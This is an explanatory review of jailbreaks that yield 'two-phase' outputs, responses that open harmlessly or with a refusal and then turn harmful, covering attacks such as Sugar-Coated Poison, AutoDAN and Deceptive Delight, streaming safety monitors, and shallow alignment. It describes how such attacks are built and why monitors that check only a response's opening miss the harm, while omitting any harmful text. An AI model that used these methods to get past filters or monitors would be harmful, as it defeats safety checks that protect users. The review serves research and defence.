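# Jailbreaks in Which Harmless Text Comes Before Harmful Content

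## What a two-phase output is and what forms it takes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developers trained it to withhold. Some jailbreaks lead to a two-phase output, a single response that begins harmlessly and later turns harmful. The model may first answer an innocent question on the same topic, or it may open with a refusal and then comply anyway. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) called this a "two-phase response" in *Sugar-Coated Poison*.

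Because the harmless text comes first, a filter that checks only the opening of such a response misses the harmful content. A model that has written its first few sentences without refusing may also be past the point where its safety training has the strongest effect.

### How a model writes a response

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" may be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026).

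A model produces its response one token at a time. Given a request x, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response Y = (y₁, …, yₘ) is therefore a product:

P(Y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the request and on everything the model has written so far, so each token in the response becomes input for all later ones.

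The model draws on that earlier text through attention. Inside the network each token becomes a list of numbers, and at every layer several attention heads compute a weighted mix of information from the tokens so far:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q comes from the current position, while K and V come from that position and all earlier ones. The product QKᵀ measures how well the current position matches each of these positions. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the vectors in K, keeps the numbers in a workable range, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Because that total is fixed, the request's tokens share it with more tokens as the response grows. A head can still keep most of its weight on the request, so researchers have to measure whether attention to the request really fades.

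A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at a given position and layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, and after the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, on hidden states to predict some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful.

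Some models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The mechanism stays the same because the reasoning consists of tokens, and the answer depends on those tokens just as it depends on the request.

### Safety training, refusals and attack success rate

Training starts with next-token prediction on text, more than 15 trillion tokens of it for Llama 3. A model at this stage will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Developers then add the two kinds of training that Zeng and colleagues describe. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For safety, these include refusals of harmful requests.

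Preference training works by comparison. People look at two responses to the same request and choose the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. If the reward model gives response A the score r(x, A) and response B the score r(x, B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. (A common variant, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model.) In the standard set-up, the score applies to the whole response. If a rater marks down a 400-token answer because of its last 100 tokens, the training process gets no direct information about where the problem began. If developers push too hard for refusals, the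 model also starts to decline harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal.

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, spell out what goes into one. A jailbreak turns a harmful request P into a new prompt P′. The model L responds to P′. A judge J, which may be a person, a word-matching rule or another model, compares the response with the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over n requests,

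ASR = (1/n) × [J(L(P′₁); P₁) + … + J(L(P′ₙ); Pₙ)]

Experimenters apply the ASR formula differently. Some count a single attempt per request and others the best of many, and judges differ widely in what they accept as harmful, so an ASR means little without its judge and number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons between attacks, or between models, fail for reasons like these. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which the experimenters put the same requests to a model several times without rewriting the prompts. A judge that looked only for refusal expressions gave an apparent success rate of 100%. When the model Qwen3 evaluated the answers, the rate was 50%, and an informal manual review put it at 42%.

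### The definition and the onset

Wu and colleagues divide the output into benign content, Y_benign, and the malicious content that follows it, Y_harmful. With a plus sign for joining two texts end to end:

Y = Y_benign + Y_harmful

The onset is the position of the first harmful token. Take a response of 400 tokens with its onset at token 301:

| Tokens | Content | What the next-token probabilities depend on |
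|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | harmless text | the request and the harmless text so far |
| 301 (the onset) | [first token of harmful content, omitted] | the request and 300 harmless tokens |
| 302–400 | [harmful content, omitted] | the request, 300 harmless tokens and the harmful text so far |

The first 300 tokens of this response, or three quarters of it, are harmless. If the request was 60 tokens long, the model has 360 tokens of context when the harmful content begins, and about 83% of them are its own harmless writing. A check of the first tenth of the response covers 40 tokens and ends 260 tokens before the harmful content.

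The pattern in the middle row of the table needs explaining, because next-token prediction tends to continue whatever course a response has already taken, which is called autoregressive consistency. After 300 harmless tokens, it should favour more harmless text. So a long harmless opening doesn't produce a harmful ending by itself, and something in the request has to prompt the shift to harmful content. The opening may make the model less likely to refuse when that shift comes.

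Real responses rarely divide as cleanly as the table does, and researchers locate the onset in different ways. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark the tokens that carry explicit risk and took the first as the onset. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at Ant Group, objects that a single token seldom has a stable label, since harm usually arises from words in combination. The team instead finds the first sentence that makes the text so far unsafe and places the onset at the start of that sentence. If the sentence containing token 301 began at token 290, the two methods would differ by eleven tokens. That difference hardly matters for a 400-token response, but it can matter a good deal when scoring how promptly a monitor reacts.

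### The forms it takes

Wu and colleagues studied a form in which the model first completes a harmless task opposite in meaning to the harmful one, then moves on to the harmful one. If the harmful request is about breaking into something, the output starts with protecting it. They built an attack around this form and attribute its success to a decline in the model's attention to the request. Because both parts share a topic, the vocabulary may change very little when the harmful part begins, which presumably makes the shift harder for keyword-based checks to detect.

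Other responses open with a refusal and then comply. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern among successful jailbreaks and named it "Refusal First", to distinguish it from answering directly. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports something similar when the task is harmless but the material the user supplies is harmful. Two annotators found responses in which the model said it could not help and then produced other harmful content. In others, the model said it was giving a more proper version of the material, but the new version was still harmful. Such inconsistencies were uncommon, with ambiguous answers making up fewer than 1% of cases. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can also train it to refuse first and then comply.

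The harmless opening can also be a disclaimer or some background instead of a refusal. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a defence that works on a model's internal activations, includes an example in which the undefended model began with a disclaimer and then built the harmful website the user had asked for. A disclaimer only warns about something, whereas a refusal states that the model will withhold it, but a reader or filter that stops after the first sentence could easily mistake one for the other.

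A response may also answer several questions, only one of them harmful, with the harmless answers first. The Ant Group team included such responses in its test set for monitors, along with responses that start with background or disclaimers. The team built these cases around harmful answers from existing datasets, so they can test whether a monitor handles such a response but do not show how often a model would write one on its own.

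Finally, a reasoning model can produce a harmless chain of thought followed by a harmful answer. Whether that counts as a single response is partly a matter of convention, because many products hide the reasoning from the user. The model predicts both parts token by token as one continuous sequence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats them as one sequence, and its dataset, StreamSafe, tracks how risk builds up sentence by sentence across the reasoning and the answer. The reverse, harmful detail in the reasoning followed by a harmless answer, also occurs but is not a two-phase output.

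### What happens inside the model as a response turns

Most early studies of jailbreaks looked inside the model only at the moment before it wrote its first token. He and colleagues pointed out that this misses any response that starts safely and changes later, so they followed the internal signals through the whole response. They studied five models from 2023 and 2024, none larger than 13 billion parameters: Llama-2 and Vicuna-1.5 in two sizes each, and Llama-3-8B. The results are out of date for current systems, and He and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently. Still, the results give a good first picture of what happens inside a model when its response turns from safe to harmful.

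To find a signal they could track, He and colleagues first took harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and had GPT-4 write a harmless counterpart for each. They then trained probes on the model's hidden states to tell the two apart. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, three types of probe all approached 99% accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards. The probes also yield a direction in the space of hidden states that runs from "harmless" to "harmful". When the researchers translated two of the three versions of this direction back into vocabulary, one end corresponded to words of agreement and the other to words of apology and refusal. Researchers call such a direction a refusal direction when its strength predicts and partly controls whether a model refuses.

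They then measured how far each attention head pushed the next token towards refusal or agreement, and found that very few heads mattered. In the same Llama-2 model, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing. He and colleagues ran the prompt and the response so far through the model again after every new token, and recorded the readings from the probe and these two heads.

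For a harmless request, the agreement signal stayed on and the refusal signal stayed low until the end. For a plain harmful request, the refusal signal rose sharply over the early tokens, the probe's readings pointed towards refusal, and the model declined. One of the attacks, DeepInception, produced traces that closely resembled those of a harmless request throughout, with hardly any internal sign of refusal.

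A prompt from another attack, AutoDAN, produced a two-phase output. At first the refusal signal was clearly raised and the model wrote a refusal, much as it would for an ordinary harmful request. Later the signal was no longer raised and the probe's readings stopped indicating refusal. At about the same point, the model began giving usable help with the harmful task.

The two attacks already differed before the response began. He and colleagues scaled the readings so that ordinary harmful requests score 1 on the refusal head and harmless requests score 1 on the agreement head. In the smaller Llama-2 model, AutoDAN prompts averaged 0.76 on the refusal head and 0.02 on the agreement head, while DeepInception prompts averaged 0.10 and 1.00. AutoDAN thus left most of the refusal signal in place at the start, but some of its prompts still succeeded.

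Across all the jailbreak prompts, He and colleagues also compared how far the activity of the key heads had shifted with how harmless the probe scored the prompt. The two were positively correlated in every model (0.64 to 0.79). Prompts that made the model refuse at first fell well below the trend, meaning that their hidden states scored as more harmful than the shift in the heads would predict. He and colleagues conclude that the model engages its refusal mechanism in these cases and that later changes in its internal representations override it.

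The traces don't fully support that conclusion. In an ordinary refusal, the signal is also strongest over the early tokens, yet no harmful text follows, so a fading refusal signal can't fully explain a turn. The readings at each step also reflect the text already written, so a low signal after the response stops refusing could just as easily be a result of the turn as its cause. A more direct test would be to keep the signal artificially high and check whether the turn still happens.

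### How common late onset is

The Ant Group team observes that most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets become harmful near the beginning, which leaves few examples with a substantial harmless opening.

Results from streaming monitors, classifiers that score a response while the model is still writing it, also suggest that most unsafe responses become unsafe early. *PGuard* (2026) replayed the scores of a monitor from Alibaba over unsafe responses from several benchmarks and noted where it first raised an alarm. Of the unsafe responses it detected, the monitor flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth. In a 400-token response, those limits are tokens 40 and 80. If the monitor always raised its first alarm exactly where the unsafe content began, a response of that length that became unsafe at token 301 would be among the remaining 7.7%.

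But monitors don't flag responses exactly at the onset of unsafe content. Fang and colleagues compared two monitors, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, with the onsets that annotators had marked in 300 responses. Both tended to flag responses before any unsafe content had appeared. Fang and colleagues suspect that the monitors react to isolated keywords. To the extent that PGuard also flags responses too early, its figures make onsets look earlier than they are. The figures also leave out the unsafe responses that PGuard missed, and responses that turn unsafe late could well be overrepresented among those.

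Detectors can differ widely in how early they flag unsafe responses. Yu and colleagues ran several guard models (classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) on the same responses. On the benchmark WildGuardTest, their own SentGuard had flagged 83% of the unsafe responses by the end of the first sentence, compared with 34% for Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and 18% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was used as a guard without special training. The point at which a guard flags a response is therefore a poor indicator of where the harmful content appears.

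Comparing one guard's results across datasets is a bit more informative. After a single sentence, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen flagged 90% of the unsafe responses in Safe-RLHF and 72% in BeaverTails, both conventional datasets. In StreamSafe, where the text includes reasoning as well as an answer, it flagged only 35% after one sentence but 88% after four. This would fit harmful content starting a few sentences later when a chain of thought comes first. The evidence is weak, however, because the guard also wrongly flagged 45% of StreamSafe's safe responses.

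Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a dataset with labels for individual sentences and words, and found that harmful words were spread roughly evenly over the length of harmful responses. Responses to harmful prompts averaged about 21 sentences, and 46% of the sentences were labeled harmful. This even spread is compatible with early onset. If every sentence had an independent 46% chance of being harmful, about 84% of responses would contain a harmful sentence among their first three. This is only a rough guide, because actual sentences are not independent and the Ant Group team reports considerable noise in the labels. Still, it suggests that a typical harmful response becomes harmful early and then mixes harmful and harmless sentences until it ends.

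All of this describes datasets whose makers mostly weren't looking for delayed harm. Li and colleagues, for example, added harmful responses from an "uncensored" model, which rarely refuses and so gives an attacker little reason to delay the harm. The rarity of late onset in such datasets is therefore almost no evidence of how often it occurs when someone is trying to cause it. The rarity also makes the datasets a weaker test. As the Ant Group team notes, a classifier can look effective on them by reacting to an unsafe request or to early words, without having to process a long harmless passage and respond only when the harm begins.

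### Disclaimers at the end and attacks over several messages

A response that gives harmful content and then closes with a warning reverses the order of a two-phase output. The harmful content begins at or near the first token, so the model failed to refuse at the point where safety training is supposed to work, and a monitor that reads the opening has a fair chance of stopping the rest. The closing warning may confuse a judge that reads the finished response, but it cannot have influenced the harmful part, because each token depends only on the tokens before it.

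Multi-turn attacks, which spread the harmless and harmful phases over several messages in a conversation, are more closely related to two-phase outputs. A well-known example is *Deceptive Delight* from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attack places a restricted topic among harmless ones, in a positive setting, and draws the model towards it over successive turns. Unit 42 tested it in 8,000 cases on eight models and reported an average ASR of 65% within three turns. The tests took place in 2024 on models that Unit 42 did not name, so the rate is a historical figure. In a follow-up, *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, Unit 42 tried Deceptive Delight and two other techniques on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and again got past their safeguards at significant rates.

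According to SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives*, the attack needs at least two turns. A third turn raised both the success rate and the harmfulness of what the model wrote, but a fourth gave poorer results. Unit 42 explains that by then the conversation contains so much unsafe text that the model's safety mechanism is more likely to react. If so, earlier harmful text can hinder an attack as well as help it.

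Multi-turn attacks differ from two-phase outputs because they are split across messages. Each turn brings a new request, which the model can refuse and a filter can inspect, and the model starts a new response with new opening words. A two-phase output has no such break between the harmless text and the harmful text that follows. The categories can overlap, since one reply within a longer conversation may itself start harmlessly and then turn harmful. The definition then applies to that reply alone.

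Unit 42 explains Deceptive Delight by comparing the model to a distracted reader. In SecurityWeek, the team said the model's "limited attention span" makes it hard to assess the whole context consistently when a prompt mixes harmless and dangerous material. This is an analogy, and Unit 42 offers no measurements of attention in the technical sense. Wu and colleagues make a more specific claim about single responses, and they measured the attention weights.

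## Does harmless text weaken a model's attention to the request?

Wu and colleagues think that a model's defences weaken while it writes because every harmless sentence takes some attention away from the request, until too little is left for the model to refuse. They call this Defense Threshold Decay and designed an attack, Sugar-Coated Poison, to exploit it. The attack worked very well on the models of its time, but there is much weaker evidence that fading attention explains its success.

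### Attention over 512 tokens

Wu and colleagues tracked attention in Llama 3 8B while it answered one harmless request, a twelve-word sentence asking for a plan to protect a government database. They let the model write 512 tokens and averaged the attention weights of all the heads in its last layer.

Over the first ten tokens, the model attended mostly to the beginning and end of the request, with the highest weight on the first token. The weight on the second half of the request then fell from about 0.3 to nearly 0, while the weight on the first half fell more slowly, to about 0.5. Wu and colleagues conclude that instructions near the end of a prompt get little scrutiny once the model has written a lot of harmless text.

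They also examined how evenly the model spread its attention over the text it had already written. For this they used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Sort n attention weights from smallest to largest, and let cumᵢ be the sum of the first i of them. Then

G = [n + 1 − 2 × (cum₁ + … + cumₙ) / cumₙ] / n

If four tokens each have a weight of 0.25, the running totals are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. These add up to 2.5, so G = (5 − 5) / 4 = 0. If the weights are instead 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, the running totals are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 1.00. These add up to 1.35, so G = (5 − 2.7) / 4 = 0.575.

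In the Llama response, the coefficient rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model focused increasingly on its most recent tokens and lost track of the overall context. The coefficient can't show that by itself, because sorting the weights discards their positions. In the second example, G is 0.575 whether the weight of 0.80 falls on the newest token or the oldest. The coefficient can also rise simply because the text gets longer. A head that always puts 80% of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly has a coefficient of 0.47 over three tokens and 0.80 over 512.

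### The attack and its results

A Sugar-Coated Poison prompt combines the harmless opposite of the harmful task with a reasoning instruction that turns the response towards the harmful task at the end. If the output contains refusal expressions, the attack reformats the instruction and tries again, for up to three rounds.

Wu and colleagues ran the attack on six models released between mid-2023 and early 2025, using all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and GPT-4 as the judge. The attack success rate averaged 87.23% across the models, with a low of 46.15% on Llama 3.1 405B and a high of 100% on Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-R1. That was the highest average among the attacks they compared.

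The results for individual models are less stable than the average. On a commonly used subset of 50 AdvBench requests, the average was almost the same as on the full set, at 87%, but the rate fell from 89% to 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rose from 46% to 68% for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama resisted the attack best on the full set, but slightly less well than Claude on the subset.

The attack's success rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on GuidedBench, which gives judges a standard reference for what a successful answer should contain. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 42.38% of GuidedBench requests, compared with 96.19% on AdvBench. With the older Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 10.35% of GuidedBench requests. Both GuidedBench rates were still the highest of the five attacks compared.

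Two sample responses in the paper's appendix suggest one reason for the gap. In both, the harmful part mostly reverses the security advice before it, for example by telling people to switch off their own protections. Such advice would be dangerous to follow but would give an intruder little practical help. Wu and colleagues say that experts or specialised models may need to check how useful the harmful outputs are.

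All of these models are now old, and there is little public evidence about newer ones. The main follow-up appears to be *CASI Leaderboard Shifts* (2026) from F5 Labs, the research team of a security company. The company added the attack to its monthly model scores in March 2026. F5 Labs reports that success rates have dropped on newer models but that the attack "still remains highly effective". It gives no success rates for the attack on those models, and its overall scores combine many attacks, so they don't show how well this one works.

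F5 Labs also describes Sugar-Coated Poison as a conversation in which the attacker makes the harmful request after several harmless exchanges, but Wu and colleagues studied a single response to a single prompt. If F5 tested what it describes, its result is better evidence about multi-turn attacks than about two-phase outputs. F5 sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

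### Whether more harmless text makes the attack stronger

If harmless text weakens a model's defences, more of it should make the attack succeed more often. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing 256 with 512 tokens of harmless text. The attack success rate rose on all six models, with increases from about 5 percentage points on Mixtral to about 25 on DeepSeek-R1.

The table compares these results with two others from the same study. One is for a version of the attack without the extra formatting, and the other is for FlipAttack, an earlier jailbreak that disguises a request by flipping its text.

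| Model | 256 tokens | 512 tokens (full attack) | No extra formatting | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.2% | 91.8% | 86.7% | 89.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.8% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 28.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 94.6% | 100% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.2% | 100% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
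| Average | 73.2% | 87.2% | 77.9% | 81.2% |

The comparison of lengths is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because Wu and colleagues controlled the length by changing both the prompt and the maximum number of tokens the model could write. That maximum normally applies to the whole response, so a low limit can cut the response off before the harmful part is complete, or before it has begun. The judge would then count the attack as a failure even if the model's defences were no stronger.

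The prompt's wording and layout also clearly matter, since removing the extra formatting lowered the average by about 9 points. The increase from 256 to 512 tokens was about 14 points. It's impossible to say how much of that increase came from the harmless text without knowing how much came from the changes to the prompt or from the token limit.

The study's ablation, a test that removes parts of an attack to see which ones matter, doesn't settle this either, because it only adds or removes the extra formatting. Every condition, including those in the appendices, keeps both the harmless task and the reasoning instruction, so the results don't show how much either one contributes. It would have been useful to test the reasoning instruction after very little harmless text, or after the same amount of text on an unrelated subject.

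Another possible explanation for Sugar-Coated Poison's success is that the model fails to recognise the prompt as harmful, which could happen even if its attention stayed steady. The attack disguises the input by openly stating only a harmless task. FlipAttack also works by disguising the input, and it came within 3 points of Sugar-Coated Poison on four of the six models. The gap was wider on Llama 3.1 405B (18 points) and DeepSeek-R1 (9 points), so something about Sugar-Coated Poison does seem to help on those models, but it could be either the harmless text or the instruction.

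### Attention falls in any long response

A more basic problem with the Llama analysis is that attention to the request faded even though the request was harmless and nothing went wrong in the response. To connect this decline with jailbreaks, Wu and colleagues would need to show that attention falls further or faster when an attack succeeds than when it fails. They plotted attention to both parts of a prompt during an attack and reported a similar decline, especially towards the end of the prompt, but they did not compare successful attacks with failed ones.

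Some decline in attention to the request is almost unavoidable as the text grows. The second half of the twelve-word request is about seven tokens long. If the model weighted every token equally after writing 512 more, those seven would receive just over 1% of its attention. The added length alone would therefore roughly account for a fall to nearly 0.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) gives a proof of the general effect. Suppose that the scores a head assigns before softmax always lie between a minimum m and a maximum M. With n tokens in the context, the weight on any one token can be at most

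e^(M − m) / n

As n grows, this limit shrinks towards zero. If the scores differ by at most 2, the numerator is e², or about 7.4, and no token among 526 can receive more than 1.4% of the attention. But if the scores can differ by 10, the numerator is about 22,000, and the limit is above 100% for a response of ordinary length, so it rules nothing out. The proof therefore shows that attention to a request must eventually fade, but not that it must fade within a few hundred tokens.

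Measurements show that harmless text often weakens a model's attention to the request. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) describes a decline in the average last-layer attention from the current token to the prompt, which is nearly the same measure that Wu and colleagues use. The decline occurs during long generation in general, even when the instructions in the prompt are still relevant. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found steep declines over much shorter distances in ordinary encyclopedia text. A token 80 places back received 92% less attention than a token 5 places back in GPT-2, 90% less in Llama 3.2 1B and 82% less in OPT-1.3B.

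None of this rules out Defense Threshold Decay. If attention to the prompt fades in every long response, an attacker could still exploit it. But the decline would also occur when a model answers safely, so it couldn't by itself explain why one response turns harmful and another doesn't.

### Whether the prompt itself loses influence

Attention weights are only an indirect measure of how much a model still uses its prompt. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured the prompt's influence more directly by placing the same human-written passage after two different prompts and comparing the model's hidden states along the passage. Because the passage was identical, any difference in the hidden states had to come from the prompts.

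The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At those rates, only 9% to 15% of the difference at token 16 would remain at token 512. This supports the first half of the hypothesis, since the prompt does lose direct influence on the model's internal state as the text gets longer.

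Xiang also warns that attention weights alone are misleading. Many models put a large share of their attention on the first token of the context, whatever that token is. This pattern, called an attention sink, carries little information about the prompt. Since Wu and colleagues found the highest weight on the very first token, a sink may account for much of the 0.5 that stayed on the first half of their request, and the apparent difference in attention between the beginning and end of the request could be partly an artefact.

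Xiang's experiment used passages unrelated to the prompts, whereas a model normally writes about what the user asked, so the response itself contains information about the request. In a two-phase output, that information describes a harmless task, so autoregressive consistency should make a shift to harmful content less likely as the prompt's direct influence fades.

The response turns harmful because the model follows an instruction in the later part of the prompt, yet the hypothesis holds that this part receives almost no attention by then. If the model had lost track of it, the model would carry on with the harmless task. For the hypothesis to hold, fading attention must weaken whatever leads the model to refuse much more than it weakens the model's ability to follow the instruction. That could be true, but Wu and colleagues offer no measurements that separate the two effects.

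### Whether low attention causes a model to comply

Even if a model's attention to the request falls before it does something harmful, the fall may not be the cause. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found across a range of language tasks that attention weights often didn't correlate with other measures of which inputs mattered. They could also find very different attention patterns that led to equivalent predictions. Their models were much simpler than current ones, but the same caution applies here.

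A better test is to change the attention and see whether the behaviour changes. Dangal and Shakya did this by raising the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they suspected help models carry information forward. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. The change had no clear effect on GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B, seemed to harm Llama 3.2 3B, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. In a separate test, how quickly a model's attention declined didn't predict how well it recalled facts from earlier in the text.

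Dangal and Shakya conclude that the average decline in attention mostly describes what a model is doing and doesn't control it. It is uncertain how far this applies to jailbreaks, because they used small models without safety training and boosted attention to grammatical words instead of a user's request. They also confirmed the increase in attention only at short distances, although they tested behaviour at longer ones.

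Xiang found clearer effects from boosting attention to the prompt itself. A large enough boost stopped or even reversed the loss of the prompt's influence on the hidden states. A mild boost made models follow their instructions better, but it also made them slightly worse at predicting text and caused them to repeat the instructions. Attention to a prompt can therefore affect behaviour, but it's less clear what a boost would do to Sugar-Coated Poison, because the prompt contains the instruction that causes the harmful turn. More attention might help the model detect the danger, or it might just help it follow the instruction.

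The closest evidence from jailbreaks comes from *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025). The paper studied four open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It measured the attention each model gave to the harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt, divided by the attention it gave to the same request on its own. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over the course of GCG, an attack that gradually optimises a string of text after the request.

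The added string was always 60 tokens long, so greater length can't explain the fall. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with two other attacks, one that rewrites the text around the request and one that fills the prompt with examples. This makes it more plausible that attention to a harmful request matters for refusal. However, they took their measurements at the first output token, before the model had written anything, so their results show that a jailbreak can draw attention away from a request without any harmless output.

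Hu and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect with a defence that makes each attention head focus on fewer tokens in the prompt. On jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded before, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 51%. The models' win rate on ordinary requests fell from 83% to 81%.

This only partly tests cause and effect. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening can also concentrate attention on the text around the harmful request, in which case the model may miss the user's intent and write something harmless. The ASR would then fall even though attention to the request had not been restored. Starting only with successful prompts also exaggerates the effect, because prompts tuned to one version of a model can easily fail after any change to it.

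*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports a more precise experiment on GCG, which blocked attention along one path at a time in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. When the formatting tokens just before the response couldn't attend to the added string, the model consistently refused. Blocking other paths restored refusal only occasionally. The researchers conclude that the string acts over a short range, near the start of the response, so we can't assume the result applies to an attack that depends on a turn hundreds of tokens later.

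Researchers could combine these methods to test Defense Threshold Decay properly. They could keep the prompt fixed, start the response with harmless passages of different lengths, and measure how often the model refuses when the response turns to harmful content. They could then repeat the test while keeping the model's attention to the parts of the prompt that signal danger from falling. If longer passages made refusals rarer in the first test but not in the second, that would strongly support the hypothesis. If refusals became just as rare in both tests, the harmless text would matter for some other reason.

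### A defence that explains the key words first

Wu and colleagues also proposed a defence, Part-of-Speech Defense, based on their hypothesis. Software picks out the verbs and nouns in a prompt, and the model must explain the most important ones before it answers. The idea is that a prompt can look harmless as a whole while its action words reveal what the response will contain.

The defence reduced the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 91.79% to 35.83% for GPT-4, and from 100% to 22.88% for DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues tested it on only these two models, and the attack was not designed to get around it.

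The defence has the model explain words, but it also includes a safety reminder to review the user's intent and refuse if the request seems improper. The experiment did not test this reminder alone, so the explanations may have contributed a lot or very little.

To check for side effects, Wu and colleagues gave both models the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. GPT-4's score rose from 3.33% to 6.66%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 76.67% to 83.33%. Those gains are one extra problem for GPT-4 and two for DeepSeek-R1, far too few to show an improvement. The results suggest that the defence did not greatly reduce mathematical ability. They are weak evidence about over-refusal, because competition problems contain almost nothing that a cautious model would decline. Harmless questions about security or medicine would have been a harder test.

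Wu and colleagues see the defence's success as support for Defense Threshold Decay, but the defence changes what the model writes at the start of its response, before any decay, and does nothing to maintain attention later. They note the resemblance to work on shallow alignment, the idea that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its response. That idea could explain the same result without assuming that attention fades.

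## Why safety training acts mainly on the first words of a response

If alignment is shallow, fading attention isn't needed to explain two-phase outputs, because safety training does little to stop harmful content once a response has opened without a refusal. There is good evidence that alignment is often shallow, but researchers disagree about why, and shallowness alone can't explain why a harmless response would turn harmful.

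### Comparing models before and after safety training

Most later work builds on evidence from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had not yet gone through safety training. To measure how far two models disagree about the next token, they used the KL divergence:

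KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the aligned model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token 90% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the aligned model gives it 60% and the base model 50%, the divergence is about 0.02.

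Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests from the benchmark HEx-PHI. They then gave the base and aligned versions of each model the same request and harmful answer up to a given token, and computed the divergence between their predictions for the next token. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. After a short stretch of harmful text, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

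In an extreme case, training might cut the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The full harmful answer would then have a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, so the model would look perfectly safe in ordinary tests. But if the response already contained that first token, the model would complete the harmful answer every time.

Qi and colleagues also showed how much a few opening words can do. On HEx-PHI, the aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock refusal phrases, and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with a single phrase. The researchers placed such phrases at the start of the base models' responses and let the models continue, with GPT-4 as the judge:

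| Share of harmful responses | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base model, least effective of five refusal openings | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Base model, most effective refusal opening | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Aligned model | 0% | 2.1% |

An unaligned model was about as safe on this test as an aligned one when its response began with a refusal. Text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to give the refused help, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary language. Safety training can therefore work as a shortcut, making refusal openings likely without changing how the base model continues them.

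### Whether newer models show the same pattern

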